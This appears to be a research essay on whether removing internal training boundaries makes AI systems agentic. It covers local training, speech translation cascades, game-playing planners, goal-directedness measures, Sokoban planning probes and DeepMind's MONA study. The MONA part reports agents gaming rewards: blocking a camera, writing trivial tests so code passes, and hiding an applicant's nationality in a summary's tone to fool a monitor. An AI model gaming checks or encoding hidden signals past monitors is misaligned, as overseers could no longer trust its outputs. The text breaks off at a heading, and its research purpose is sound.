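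$$h_k=F_k(\mathrm{sg}[h_{k-1}]),\qquad L_k=\ell\big(g_k(h_k),\,y\big)$$

where sg is the stop-gradient. The loss *L*ₖ adjusts only block *k* and its head. After training, researchers discard the heads and use the last block's answer.

All the blocks learn to predict the same label, but an early block gets no information about how later blocks will use its output, so it tends to keep whatever its own small head can use immediately. Suppose a faint texture helps to tell two breeds of dog apart, but only after several more layers have combined it with the shape of the ears. The first head can't use the texture, so its block may drop it, and later blocks can't recover it if that happens.

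How much accuracy is lost by training locally instead of end to end depends heavily on the method and the task. *The Price of Locality* (2026) reports large drops. On CIFAR-100, a set of small images in 100 classes, its best local method reached 72.43%, compared with 80.19% for end-to-end training. On Tiny-ImageNet, which is harder, local training reached 55.93% and end-to-end training 67.24%.

Su, Zhu and colleagues (2025), in *MAN++*, got much better results on ImageNet, a larger set of photographs. They started from existing local methods. One of these, InfoPro, also trains each block to keep enough information for a decoder to reconstruct the image. MAN++ adds a running average of the next block's parameters, which it copies into the current block's head. No gradient passes back, but the head comes to resemble the block that will use the output. These are the error rates:

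| Network and images | Blocks | End to end | Earlier local method | With MAN++ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-101, ImageNet | 2 | 22.03% | 21.85% | 21.54% |
| ResNet-101, ImageNet | 4 | 22.03% | 22.81% | 21.66% |
| VGG-13, ImageNet | 10 | 28.41% | 35.60% | 30.93% |
| ResNet-110, CIFAR-10 | 55 | 5.42% | 13.22% | 8.67% |

The earlier method is InfoPro, except for VGG-13, where it is the simpler DGL. With two blocks, InfoPro did slightly better than end-to-end training, although the first block learned nothing from the second. With four blocks, it did worse than end-to-end training, but copying parameters removed the gap. With ten or more blocks, copying parameters only reduced the gap. Copying also makes the boundary between blocks less strict, because an early block then learns something about the later ones.

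The end-to-end networks may not be the strongest possible baselines. When Su and colleagues tested vision transformers, a newer type of network, the end-to-end error rose from 35.59% for the smallest model to 39.18% for the largest. This suggests overfitting, in which a network learns accidental features of its training images. Local training had lower error at all three sizes, by at most 0.45 percentage points, possibly because it limited the overfitting.

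*Toward On-Chip Training of Spiking Neural Networks for Dense Event-Based Vision* (2026) gives this explanation for a similar result. The networks estimated how far each point in a scene moves from one moment to the next. Block-by-block training had an average error of 1.197 pixels, compared with 1.250 for end-to-end training. When the researchers froze the auxiliary heads at their random starting values, the error was almost four times that of end-to-end training. In this case, a good local target mattered far more than running the gradient through the whole network.

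Wider layers may also help. *Increasing Width Allows Greedy Layer-wise Training to Rival End-to-End Backpropagation* (2026) reports that they let layer-by-layer training catch up with end-to-end training in self-supervised learning, where a network learns from unlabelled data. A wide layer presumably has room for information that its own target doesn't require. *Eigen Neural Network* (2025) reports that a block-by-block method beat standard end-to-end training on nearly every benchmark, but that method also uses its own loss function, so the boundaries aren't the only difference between the two.

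Local learning has done less well in language models. Moon, Zaheer and colleagues (2026), in *Greedy Local Learning for Language Model Pretraining*, split models of about 125 million and 400 million parameters into two or four blocks and trained each block to predict the next token. They measured performance by the natural logarithm of the probability the model gives the correct token, in nats. With four blocks and simple heads, the larger model was 0.112 nats worse than the end-to-end version. The best four-block configuration was 0.062 nats worse, which means that the end-to-end model typically gave the correct token about 6% more probability. With two blocks, the larger model's smallest gap was 0.027 nats.

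The first block alone predicted almost as well as all four together, which Moon and colleagues call representation myopia. Training the first block to predict the next two tokens rewarded it for keeping information that wasn't useful yet, and lowered the larger model's gap from 0.075 to 0.062 nats. Using the same target at every boundary raised the gap to 0.086. Moon and colleagues suspect this is because too few layers remain near the end of the network to benefit from the extra information. A good local target therefore seems to depend on where the boundary is.

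Moon and colleagues trained all the models on the same amount of text, but not with the same amount of computation. In the best four-block version of the larger model, the heads increased training computation by 48%. An end-to-end model could have used that computation to train on more text, so the gap at equal computation is probably wider. It's also unclear how the gap changes with scale. With four blocks, it shrank from the smaller model to the larger, but with two blocks it grew for two of the three types of head.

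People split networks this way mainly to save memory and train the blocks on separate machines. The boundaries wouldn't help anyone inspect the system, since the data crossing them is still rows of numbers.

### Speech translation

In a speech translation cascade, a recognizer transcribes the speech and a translator turns the transcript into another language, so the boundary between the two is text that people can read. A direct model goes from sound to translated text without a transcript in between.

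The translator in a cascade inherits the recognizer's mistakes. If the recognizer writes "fifty" when the speaker said "fifteen", the translator gets a sentence that makes sense and has no recording to check it against. The transcript also leaves out tone of voice. A direct model avoids both problems, but its developers need recordings paired with translations. *Hearing to Translate* (Papi, Garcia Gilabert and colleagues, 2025) points out that such pairs are scarce, while a cascade's developers can train each component on the large existing datasets for recognition and text translation.

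So far, the advantage in data has mostly mattered more. The International Conference on Spoken Language Translation (IWSLT) runs the field's main competition every year. *Findings of the IWSLT 2025 Evaluation Campaign* (Abdulmumin, Agostinelli and colleagues, 2025) reports that 32 teams took part that year. Papi and colleagues write that cascades outperformed direct systems in the 2024 and 2025 competitions across several language pairs and recording conditions, especially cascades that used a large language model as the translator. *MLLP-VRAIN UPV system for the IWSLT 2026 Simultaneous Speech Translation task* (2026) cites the 2025 results as a reason for its team to enter a cascade again in 2026.

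Papi and colleagues also tested 22 systems on 16 benchmarks. Twelve were cascades, four were older direct models, and six were speech language models, in which an adapter feeds the output of an audio encoder straight into a large language model. Cascades were the most reliable overall, but the newest speech language models matched or beat them in some cases, and the older direct models came last. This suggests that whether a system includes a large language model matters more than whether it transcribes the speech first.

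Results for Voxtral, one of the speech language models, show how close the two designs have become. Software estimated the quality of each translation on a scale from 0 to 100. On clean speech translated from English, Voxtral scored 94.7, and a cascade of the recognizer Whisper and the language model Aya scored 93.2. On clean speech translated into English, the cascade led by 92.6 to 91.8. The two tied in both directions on speeches from the European Parliament. Voxtral was slightly ahead when speakers mixed two languages. When speakers switched from standard Mandarin to a regional dialect, Voxtral's quality dropped by 18% and the cascade's by 39%. A transcript may lose a lot of information when the speech is in dialect.

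The same data show how transcription errors pass through the text interface, and that no translator could make up for a bad transcript. On a benchmark of short YouTube clips with background noise, the cascade with Aya as the translator scored 66.2 with Whisper as the recognizer, 53.7 with OWSM and 36.6 with Seamless. With Whisper as the recognizer, changing the translator moved the score only between 63.9 and 66.2.

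Some recognizers can also translate by themselves, which allows a closer comparison. *How to Evaluate Speech Translation with Source-Aware Neural MT Metrics* (2025) used the same recognizers alone and in a cascade with a separate translator, and the cascades generally did better. But the added translator has its own parameters and training data, so this comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the boundary either.

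Direct models have a clearer lead when the output is speech. *Benchmarking Speech-to-Speech Translation Models* (2026) compares two cascades with two end-to-end systems. For translations out of English, software rated the naturalness of the end-to-end systems' voices at 4.32 and 3.65, and the cascades' at 2.66 and 2.41. Giving the cascades a better speech synthesizer might close part of that gap. For translations into English, Qwen3-Omni, an end-to-end speech language model, also had the highest text quality of the four systems.

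For translation into text, these results count against the claim that boundaries always reduce performance. A person can read everything that passes from recognizer to translator, yet cascades have matched or beaten direct models on several benchmarks. The margins are small, though, and Papi and colleagues tested only models with fewer than 32 billion parameters. If developers collect or generate more paired recordings and translations, cascades will lose some of their advantage.

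### Language models built from separate experts

Developers may also train parts of a language model separately because data is scarce or private. *FlexOlmo* (2025) describes a model that several data owners can build together while each trains on its own data. Each owner trains a copy of the same public seven-billion-parameter model on 50 billion tokens, and the developers then combine the copies as experts in one network. A small router selects the experts that handle each token. The largest version has 37 billion parameters and uses four of its eight experts at a time. The only joint step is an optional, brief round of router training on public data.

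To judge the effect of this arrangement, the developers trained ordinary mixtures of experts on all the data together. With four data sets and the same amount of computation as FlexOlmo, a jointly trained mixture could process only half the data, and it averaged 46.3 on 24 tasks. With twice the computation, it processed all the data and averaged 51.5. Joint training therefore took twice as much computation per token, so a comparison at equal computation gives the separately trained experts twice as much data to learn from. Which comparison is fairer depends on whether a developer is short of computation or of data.

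### AlphaGo's two networks

The original AlphaGo, which DeepMind built to play Go, looked ahead with a search program that used two networks. One selected promising moves, and the other estimated who would win from the resulting positions. DeepMind (2017) replaced the two with a single network in AlphaGo Zero.

Silver, Schrittwieser and colleagues, in *Mastering the Game of Go without Human Knowledge*, tested this change separately. They trained merged and separate networks on the same recorded games with the same loss:

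$$\ell=(z-v)^2-\sum_a \pi_a\log p_a+c\lVert\theta\rVert^2$$

Here *z* is the winner of the game and *v* is the network's prediction of it. The search gave each move *a* a probability *π*ₐ, and training moves the network's prediction *p*ₐ toward it. The last term keeps the parameters *θ* small. In a merged network, training adjusts the same layers to reduce the errors in both predictions.

They then connected each network to the same search program and gave each pairing five seconds per move. Merging added around 600 Elo points, a lead that corresponds to winning about 97% of games. The merged network was slightly worse at predicting moves but better at predicting winners. Part of the gain came from speed, but Silver and colleagues give more weight to the shared layers, which had to learn a representation that worked for both tasks.

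Removing this division produced a large gain, but the division wasn't quite an internal boundary between components, because the two networks had never passed results to each other. Both passed their results to the search, and the boundary between network and search remained. The network learned to imitate the search's choice of moves, and no gradient ran through the search. The search also accounted for much of the program's strength. The final AlphaGo Zero had a rating of 5,185, while its network alone, playing the move to which it gave the highest probability, was rated 3,055.

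### A world model trained for planning

AlphaGo Zero looked ahead by using the actual rules of Go. MuZero, a later DeepMind program, learned its own model of the game. An encoder turns what the program sees into a vector, and the world model predicts how that vector changes after each possible move. As *Procedural Generalization by Planning with Self-Supervised World Models* (2021) explains, MuZero learns by running the model forward *K* steps and adding up three errors at each step:

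$$\ell=\sum_{k=0}^{K}\left(\ell_k^{\text{policy}}+\ell_k^{\text{value}}+\ell_k^{\text{reward}}\right)$$

The loss measures errors in predicting which action to choose, how much reward will follow in the long run and how much comes immediately. Nothing in the loss requires the vector to describe the board or the screen. If two positions differ only in a detail that never affects the score, the model can treat them as the same. According to *Reinforcement Learning* (2024), a survey of the field, this method worked for Go, chess, the Japanese game shogi and Atari video games. Developers no longer had to supply a simulator for the search.

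The world model became narrow as a result. *What model does MuZero learn?* (He, Moerland and colleagues, 2023) found that the model was poor at evaluating ways of playing that it had not met in training. MuZero still played well because its search favoured the actions that its own network suggested, and the model was more accurate for those. The model therefore suited MuZero's own planner but would have been a poor guide for a different one.

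MuZero also needed a great deal of experience. EfficientZero, a 2021 successor, gave the world model back a target of its own. After each action, training compares the vector the model predicted, *ẑ*, with the vector *z* that the encoder produces from what actually appeared. Leaving out a further transformation of both vectors, the added loss is

$$\ell_{\text{consistency}}=-\cos\big(\hat z_{t+1},\,\mathrm{sg}[z_{t+1}]\big)$$

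which is lowest when the two point the same way. *UniZero* (2024) writes the observed vector with a stop-gradient, so training moves the prediction toward the observation and not the reverse. The model now learns something from every frame, even if the score hasn't changed for minutes.

*Agents Explore the Environment Beyond Good Actions to Improve Their Model* (2023) notes that EfficientZero exceeded average human performance on Atari games after only two hours of play. EfficientZero had two other improvements, but the survey reports that the added target contributed most. The world model also learned from the planning errors, so this was joint training with intermediate supervision.

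However, *LightZero* (2023), a set of benchmarks for programs of this kind, reports that the extra target slowed early learning on board games. Successive board positions differ by only one piece, and the paper suggests that the added loss may then interfere with the rest of the training.

### Agency before and after

Removing boundaries did not turn the recognizers or translators into agents, so it is not sufficient for agency. Like NVIDIA's steering network, an image network trained end to end still gives one answer for each image, and a direct translation model still produces a translation. Some speech language models could act as agents if given tools, but so could the language model inside a cascade.

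These tasks don't reward planning, though, so the experiments can't show whether joint training produces agency in systems that act over many steps. Simultaneous translation comes slightly closer to rewarding planning, because the system has to decide whether to translate now or wait for more speech, but a cascade has to make that decision too.

The game-playing systems had plenty of opportunity to act, but they were agents before anyone removed a boundary. AlphaGo already planned its moves to win when it had two separate networks. Its developers had trained one network to choose winning moves and the other to predict the winner, so both served the same goal without being trained as one network.

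MuZero gives the agency claim more support. A program that applies the rules of chess works the same way no matter which player is meant to win. MuZero replaced that program with a world model that learned only what matters for reward and for choosing actions. Joint training thus made an existing goal shape a component that had been independent of it. The goal still came from the reward the developers chose, and the planning came from a search program they wrote.

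This effect could matter a good deal in systems that learn to act over long periods. People might rely on a world model for a neutral account of a situation when the model has learned to represent only what its planner needs. If developers also leave out the search program, a network that has to win games must do any planning internally, and some game-playing networks appear to have learned to do this.

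## Tests for planning and goals inside trained systems

A network that wins games without a search program may be planning, or it may have learned many good reactions. Its win rate can't show which, because either could produce the same moves. It is even harder to tell whether a whole system has a goal. Researchers have tried to answer both questions by studying behaviour or looking inside networks.

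### Changing the effects of actions

In *Discovering Agents*, Kenton, Kumar and colleagues (2022) give a causal definition of an agent as, roughly, a system that would change how it behaves if its actions had different effects. Suppose someone rewires a heater so that switching it on cools the room. A person who wants warmth soon learns to leave it off. A simple thermostat keeps switching it on as the room gets colder, so by this test it isn't an agent. The paper also gives an algorithm for finding agents from data.

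For a trained network, the result can depend on whether the test includes training. For example, if a network learned a box-pushing game and the game was then changed so that boxes moved the opposite way, the network would probably keep making its old moves and fail as long as its parameters stayed fixed. If its developers retrained it on the changed game, it would learn different moves, so the network and its training process together might pass. Almost any system that learns from reward passes when the test includes training, with or without internal boundaries.

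### A numerical measure

This test sorts systems into agents and non-agents. *Measuring Goal-Directedness* (MacDermott, Fox and colleagues, 2024) instead proposes a score, based on the philosopher Daniel Dennett's view that we are justified in ascribing goals to a system when doing so helps us predict what it does.

In their example, a mouse stands in the middle of a corridor with cheese at one end, and it runs toward the cheese 80% of the time. A prediction that assumes no goal gives each direction a probability of one half. A prediction that assumes the mouse wants cheese uses a utility *U*, which is 1 if it gets the cheese and −1 if it doesn't, and gives action *d* in situation *s* the probability

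$$\pi_\beta(d\mid s)=\frac{\exp\big(\beta\,\mathbb E[U\mid d,s]\big)}{\sum_{d'}\exp\big(\beta\,\mathbb E[U\mid d',s]\big)}$$

The number *β* measures competence. At *β* = 0 the mouse chooses at random, and at very high values it almost always makes the best choice. Setting *β* to log 2 gives a probability of 0.8, which exactly matches the mouse's behavior.

The score is the improvement in the average log probability of the system's actual choices when the prediction assumes the goal:

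$$\mathrm{MEG}_U(\pi)=\max_\beta\;\mathbb E_\pi\Big[\sum_D\Big(\log \pi_\beta(D\mid s_D)-\log\frac{1}{n_D}\Big)\Big]$$

Here *D* runs over the system's decisions, *s*_D is the situation it faces at each one, and *n*_D is the number of options. In longer tasks, the formula for *π*_β also accounts for later decisions. MEG stands for maximum entropy goal-directedness. The mouse scores −0.50 − (−0.69) = 0.19, and a mouse that always found the cheese would score 0.69.

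Random behaviour scores zero, and so does any behaviour measured against an outcome it can't affect. In a small grid world, the best policy's score fell as the target area grew, because reaching a large target is weaker evidence of trying to reach it.

The score depends heavily on which outcomes the researcher considers. If the utility function can refer to the system's own actions, every fixed rule gets the maximum score, much as Shah's twitching robot maximized a utility function made to fit it. MacDermott and colleagues avoid this by defining goals over other variables, such as states of the world. But if the researcher leaves out the outcome the system pursues, the score will be too low.

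A high score for a whole system would not by itself show unified agency. Suppose a car's perception component always picks the accurate report and its planner always picks the quicker route. A utility function that adds accuracy and speed would predict both choices perfectly, so the two separate goals would look like one. A researcher would need to test a case where the goals conflict, such as when a false report of an obstacle would get the passenger home sooner. If the perception component gave false reports in this and other cases where they helped the planner, that would be evidence that it served the planner's goal.

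### Where the system ends

Abel, Barreto and colleagues argue in *Agency Is Frame-Dependent* (2025) that no test can establish agency without some prior choices, which they call a reference frame. These choices are where the system ends and its environment begins, which variables to use in judging whether the system causes its own actions, which goals count as meaningful, and which changes in behaviour count as adapting. For example, a broken thermostat that always sets the room to 20 degrees could count as having the goal of doing so, unless the observer has a reason to exclude such goals.

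The choice of edge matters for internal boundaries. Abel and colleagues give the example of a reinforcement learner built on a neural network. An observer could draw the agent's edge around all the layers or around only the last few. In the second case, the early layers are part of the environment and supply the agent's observations.

This makes it easy to move the agent's outer boundary when the system changes. In a car with separate components, people tend to treat the planner as the agent and perception as its instrument. If engineers merge the two into one network, it is natural to draw the boundary around the whole system, and the car seems to have become a single agent. Part of that impression comes from moving the boundary, so a fair comparison has to draw it in the same place before and after the merge.

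Abel and colleagues give a philosophical argument, not a formal proof, and leave open how to choose a frame. Agency can still be measured if their conclusion is right, just as people measure speed, which also depends on a frame of reference. But a claim that a system "became an agent" is incomplete without a specified frame.

### A network that learned to plan

The most detailed evidence of planning inside a network comes from Sokoban, a puzzle in which the player pushes boxes onto targets. The player can't pull them, so one wrong push can make a level unsolvable.

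*An investigation of model-free planning* (Guez, Mirza and colleagues, 2019) introduced DRC, a network that solved 99% of standard Sokoban levels by the end of training. It learned by model-free reinforcement learning, so its designers gave it neither a model of the game nor a search program. The best-known version has three layers, which run three times before each move and hold their memory in grids that match the shape of the board. Because the network did better with extra time before moving, Guez and colleagues suspected that it planned.

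Bush, Chung and colleagues (2025), in *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, looked for the plans inside the network. They trained linear probes, simple classifiers that predict some fact from a network's internal numbers. For each square of the board, one probe predicted which direction the player would next push a box off it, if at all, and another predicted which direction the player would next enter it from. Each probe had just 160 parameters and received only the numbers stored for that one square, so it could hardly solve the puzzle by itself. The probes did far better than similar ones that were given the board instead of the network's memory.

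Together, the predictions for all the squares formed connected routes from boxes to targets. The routes grew forward from the boxes and backward from the targets, several at a time. In some levels, the network began with an obvious but blocked route, then replaced it with a longer one that worked.

To test whether the network used these plans, Bush and colleagues edited them. Each class of prediction corresponds to a direction in the network's memory, a list of numbers *w*. Adding it to the memory *g* at one square,

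$$g' = g + w$$

pushes the network toward representing, for example, "the player will never step here". They built levels with a short route and a long one, wrote "never" along the short route, and marked the start of the long one. Depending on the layer they edited, the player took the long route in 90% to 99% of levels. When they did the same with the route of a box, the edit succeeded in 56% to 81%. Random edits of similar size succeeded in at most about a third of levels on average.

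Taufeeque, Quirke and colleagues ran a harder test in *Planning in a recurrent neural network that plays Sokoban* (2024), using a network of the same design but difficult standard levels instead of handmade ones. Their box probe predicted more than 90% of box moves 50 steps ahead. Using the probe to edit the network's memory changed the next move as intended 49% of the time. The network often kept its original move when the new one would have trapped a box. The figure rose to 82.5% when the researchers counted an edit as successful if any of the three other directions worked.

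Both groups also gave the network extra thinking steps by showing it the same board several times before letting it act. The plans became more accurate with each step. In the 2024 study, six thinking steps raised the success rate by 4.7%. The network solved some levels only with this extra time. Without it, the network pushed its first box onto a target about four steps too early on those levels, sometimes blocking the other boxes.

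The network also gained planning time on its own. Early in a level, it sometimes walked in a circle without touching a box, although every step reduced its reward. Its plans improved about 60% faster per step during these circles than at comparable moments elsewhere. When the researchers gave it six thinking steps at the start, about three quarters of the early circles disappeared. Training had apparently taught the network to accept a slightly lower reward in exchange for a better plan.

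### How the plans form

*Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels* (Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues, 2025) traced much of the planning process in the network's parameters. Of the 96 grids in the network's memory, 59 store plans. In one such grid, a high number at a square means a box there will move to the right.

The network first marks squares next to boxes and targets. Small filters then extend each path one square at a time, forward from the boxes and backward from the targets. These filters encode partial knowledge of the game's rules, including where a box ends up after a push. Walls produce negative numbers, which travel back along a path and erase it. If two routes compete for the same box, each weakens the other until only the stronger remains. When the researchers cut the connections that cause this competition, both routes stayed active.

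Erasing what the 59 grids had stored from earlier steps reduced the share of levels solved by 57.6%, compared with 10.5% for the other 37. The main findings also held for four more networks trained from different random starting points.

The 2024 study found no sign that the network compared several plans, but reported this conclusion with low confidence. The competing routes in the later study look like a simple form of such comparison. Taufeeque and colleagues now call the network a mesa-optimizer, their term for what Shah called an inner optimizer.

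They also found that the network's internal values differ from the reward. Training penalized each step by 0.1, but the strength of a stored path doesn't reflect its length. The network usually takes the shorter route only because that route connects to the target first, and the researchers could use this to make it take the longer one. The difference is harmless in Sokoban, but it is an example of a system that doesn't represent its training reward exactly.

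This is the best evidence so far that a planner can form without designers supplying one. Researchers could read the plans, change them and predict the resulting behaviour. They could then explain in some detail how the network's parameters produce the plans. This answers a common doubt about the agency claim, that reward alone might produce only habits. But the plans extend only to the end of a level, as does the credit for rewards in training, so the network is at most a partial agent in Demski's sense.

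### The task or the missing boundary

Systems with an explicit planner, such as MuZero, also plan in Sokoban, so planning may come from the task, which penalizes hasty moves, rather than from the absence of a boundary between planner and executor. Training may produce a planner when designers don't supply one because the reward is hard to get without planning.

In *Predicting Future Actions of Reinforcement Learning Agents*, Chung, Niekum and Krueger (2024) compare explicit planners, implicit planners like DRC, and systems that don't plan. They place most model-free methods in the last group. Such systems usually learn from reward through a single network with no internal boundary, yet they typically do poorly on tasks that require planning, so removing boundaries is not enough to produce planning. DRC's repeated computation probably helps, although Bush and colleagues also found signs of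 planning in a network without it. They found similar signs in a DRC network that played a small version of Pac-Man, but they leave open whether an ordinary network would learn to plan in an ordinary environment.

Existing performance figures don't isolate the boundary's effect either. Guez and colleagues report 84% on Sokoban for MCTSnets, a system with built-in search, against DRC's 99%. But MCTSnets learned by imitating an expert, so the two systems differ in more than where their planning comes from.

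A matched comparison would train three versions of one network on the same levels, with the same reward and amount of computation. One version would learn end to end. Another would have stop-gradients between its layers and a local target for each. The third would combine a separately trained model of the game with a planner. Researchers would then apply the same probes, edits and thinking steps to all three. They would also need easy levels that a player can solve without looking ahead. If plans appeared in every version on the hard levels and in none on the easy ones, the task would be the likely cause. If the version with stop-gradients performed as well as the others but never formed plans, that would support the claim that removing internal boundaries makes trained systems agentic.

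Even then, the comparison would show only whether planning had formed. A test for unified agency would need a component with its own job that sometimes conflicts with winning, such as reporting the state of the Sokoban board to people. Researchers could then check whether joint training made the reports less accurate when inaccuracy helped the player.

### Parts and wholes in language models

Nobody has traced plans in a large language model as completely as in DRC. Several researchers have instead measured how well such models use their abilities toward a goal in the prompt. Everitt, Gârbacea and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models*, compare a model's result on a whole task with the result it should achieve given its skill at each part:

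$$\mathrm{GD}=\frac{\mathbb E[R_{\text{actual}}]-\mathbb E[R_{\text{random}}]}{\mathbb E[R_{\text{full use}}]-\mathbb E[R_{\text{random}}]}$$

*R* is the score on the task. Suppose a model has to build the tallest possible tower from two blocks. Random choices average 15 centimetres, the model's towers average 17, and its skill at measuring blocks would allow an average of 18. Its goal-directedness is 2/3. A model with little skill can still have a goal-directedness of 1 if it does as well as that skill allows, so the measure separates effort from ability.

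The models could measure each block any number of times, but every measurement was noisy. All eight models took fewer measurements per block when measuring was a step in a larger task than when it was the whole task. One of them, Gemini 1.5 Pro, wrote that it should probably measure each block several times, then measured each only once and built a poor pair of towers. Telling a model to try hard helped only a little.

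Success on the parts of a task thus didn't reliably predict success on the whole task. GPT-4 and GPT-4o were almost perfect at building a given arrangement of blocks, but did no better than the other models when they also had to choose the arrangement. The length of the text didn't explain the drop. But the models ranked in roughly the same order on all four main tasks, so how fully a model uses its abilities may be a fairly stable trait. Such a trait is different from having one goal across tasks, since each task came with its own goal. Training models to keep answers short may also have made them measure less carefully.

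Those models date from early 2025 or before, but newer ones show a similar gap. *Foundations of Proactive Agents* (2026) scores agents on the quality of their content and on how fully they complete the task. Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 scored 74.7 for content and 58.1 for completion, and OpenAI's GPT 5.6 Sol scored 67.0 and 34.9. The benchmark doesn't test each part separately, so the shortfall could reflect missing skills as well as unused ones.

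*A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* (Arghal, Chen and colleagues, 2026) combines behavioural tests with probes. The researchers had GPT-OSS-20B, an open model from OpenAI, move through grids to a goal square. When a locked door blocked the way, the model fetched the key and reached the goal every time. When they removed the door, the model still picked up the key, now useless, in 17% of runs, and three quarters of its wrong moves were toward the key. The researchers suspect that the model had learned to associate keys with progress in games. If so, that association was competing with the goal in the prompt.

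Probes recovered a rough map of the grid from the model's internal numbers. On average, about 58% of the moves that were wrong on the real grid were right on the recovered map. Many of the model's mistakes may therefore come from an inaccurate map of the grid rather than a weak goal.

But a probe can find information that the network doesn't use, so the successful edits matter more than the accuracy of the probes. When Arghal and colleagues altered the model's internal numbers at a single layer, near where they had read the map, its moves didn't change. The moves changed only when they altered all the layers at once, at certain positions in the text. In Sokoban, a probe predicted the player's future directions fairly well, but edits based on it changed the next move only 7% of the time. Taufeeque and colleagues later found that such probes had partly relied on numbers that merely correlated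 with the plan.

### Goals across tasks

DRC performs only one task, so its plans can't show whether training a general system on many tasks gives it one overall goal. Language models offer a better test, and the evidence so far suggests that they develop separate planning abilities. *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale* (2026) examines how Qwen3 models with up to 14 billion parameters choose a word in advance and prepare the text that leads to it. Larger models did this more often, but they didn't use the same internal mechanism for every task, and common kinds of planning developed sooner. The tasks were simple, however, and larger models might connect these separate abilities.

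Mistakes offer another clue, because a system that pursues the wrong goal should tend to go wrong in the same way each time. Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026), in *The Hot Mess of AI*, have models repeat a task many times and divide their error into a consistent part, the squared bias, and an inconsistent part, the variance:

$$\text{incoherence}=\frac{\text{variance}}{\text{bias}^2+\text{variance}}$$

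If the right answer is 10 and a model always answers 12, the squared bias is 4, the variance is 0 and the incoherence is 0. If it answers 8 half the time and 12 the other half, the average is right, the variance is 4 and the incoherence is 1.

In tests on science questions, programming and safety-related choices, models became more incoherent as they reasoned longer or took more actions. Even on the same science question or programming task, longer attempts were more incoherent than shorter ones. Larger Qwen3 models were more consistent on easy questions but less consistent on the hardest ones, though the results on the hardest questions were very noisy.

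These results are evidence against the idea that the system steadily pursues one wrong goal through a long task. They don't rule it out, because inconsistent mistakes can also come from limited skill, just as a chess player who is determined to win may still blunder differently in every game.

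## Experiments that keep a boundary for safety

A more direct way to test whether removing a boundary makes a system agentic is to train the same model twice, once with a block in the training signal and once without, and compare the two versions' behavior and performance. Farquhar, Varma and colleagues ran experiments of this kind at Google DeepMind, reported in *MONA* (2025). Shah, the senior author, had debated integrated systems with Drexler six years earlier.

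The paper is about reward hacking, in which a system earns a high reward in a way its developers wouldn't want. Some hacks take a single step, such as telling users what they want to hear. Others take several steps that each look harmless, and an early step can weaken the checks on a later one. MONA targets only the multi-step hacks, which are usually harder for people to detect.

### Credit for one step at a time

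Ordinary reinforcement learning credits an action with the whole return, including the later rewards. MONA, short for "myopic optimization with non-myopic approval", keeps the immediate reward *r*ₜ but replaces all the later ones with one number:

$$r_t+A(s_t,a_t)$$

Here *A* is the approval, an overseer's estimate of how useful action *a*ₜ in situation *s*ₜ will be for the rest of the task. The overseer makes this estimate without seeing the outcome. In practice, the training software splits each attempt into single steps and treats each step as a complete episode, so later rewards can't reinforce earlier actions. A stop-gradient between them would have a similar effect.

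A system trained this way can still carry out long plans. In *MONA*, a blog post about the paper, Farquhar, Lindner and Shah distinguish between foresight that comes from the reward and foresight that comes from optimization. With MONA, all the foresight comes from the reward, so training favours a step only if the overseer could see in advance why it was a good idea.

The simplest test environment, Camera Dropbox, is a four-by-four grid with two boxes and a hole in one corner. The agent earns a reward of 1 for each box it pushes into the hole and loses 0.01 per move. The designers want the agent to push in just one box, so the episode ends when a camera detects a box falling in. But the agent can block the camera with a box and then push both boxes into the hole.

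Suppose the agent could push one box into the hole in five moves, or block the camera and push in both in fifteen. Ignoring discounting, the direct route is worth 0.95 and the detour 1.85 under ordinary reinforcement learning, so training favours the detour. The MONA overseer judges each new position by how well it suits someone who plans to push in one box. A move toward the hole leaves four more moves, so it earns −0.01 + 0.96 = 0.95. A move toward the camera leaves six, so it earns −0.01 + 0.94 = 0.93. The agent goes straight to the hole because the overseer does not count the reward for the second box.

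*Extending MONA in Camera Dropbox* (Heath, 2026) reports results from the DeepMind team's released data. After training, the ordinary agent hacked in 91.5% of episodes and did the task as intended in 7.7%. The MONA agent hacked in 0% and did the task as intended in 99.9%. Before the penalty for moves, the ordinary agent therefore earned about 1.9 per episode and the MONA agent about 1.0. The designers' ideal reward, which the agents never saw, subtracts 1 for the second box. Under that reward, the ordinary agent averaged about 0.08 and the MONA agent about 1.0.

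To test whether the MONA agent had simply never discovered the hack, Farquhar and colleagues started MONA training from an agent that always hacked. That agent unlearned the hack in about as many steps as a new agent needed to learn the task.

### Tests with a language model

The other two environments use Gemini 1.5 Flash, a Google language model, and have only two steps each. In both, the ordinary and MONA agents receive the same rewards, including a reward for the first step. They differ only in whether the second step's reward also counts toward the first step.

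In the programming environment, the model writes ten tests for a coding problem and then writes code to pass them. Another model rates whether the tests are valid and correct, but not whether they cover the whole problem. The reward for the code is the share of those tests it passes, minus a small penalty for length.

After about 500 training steps, the ordinary agent had learned to write correct but trivial tests. For a problem about sorting a list, it wrote the same test ten times, using a list that was already in order. Its code then returned the list unchanged, which took eight fewer characters than sorting it and reduced the length penalty by 0.016. The MONA agent wrote varied tests and sorted the list. Over ten runs of each method, the ordinary agent earned more of the reward used in training, but the MONA agent did much better on separate high-quality tests.

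Gemini was already good at such problems, so the researchers told it to act as a bad programmer to leave room for improvement. They think this instruction affected how it explored and learned, so MONA's advantage may be larger or smaller in ordinary programming.

In the loan environment, the model summarizes a loan application and then accepts or rejects it on the basis of the summary alone. The researchers invented the data so that the applicant's nationality predicts the rewarded decision every time, while cash flow predicts it 70% of the time. The model should ignore nationality, and a monitor penalizes any hint of it in the summary. A decision that matches the data earns 1 and any other decision earns −1, so an agent that relies on cash flow can average

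$$0.7\times 1+0.3\times(-1)=0.4$$

The MONA agent reached about that level. The ordinary agent scored almost perfectly, although the monitor's average penalty stayed below 0.002 on a scale from 0 to 1. The ordinary agent had learned to hide the nationality in the tone of the summary. It described a Welsh teacher, whom the data favoured, as having a very low debt-to-income ratio, but wrote that an English teacher with identical finances had very little disposable income. When the researchers changed only the nationality in the applications, the ordinary agent's score fell sharply and the MONA agent's stayed about the same.

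The penalty probably didn't teach the agent to hide the information. In one experiment, the researchers accidentally reversed the penalty's sign, so the agent earned reward for mentioning nationality, but it still hid the nationality. They suspect Gemini already tended to avoid mentioning nationality, which made a hidden signal easier to learn than an open one.

### What the tests say about agency

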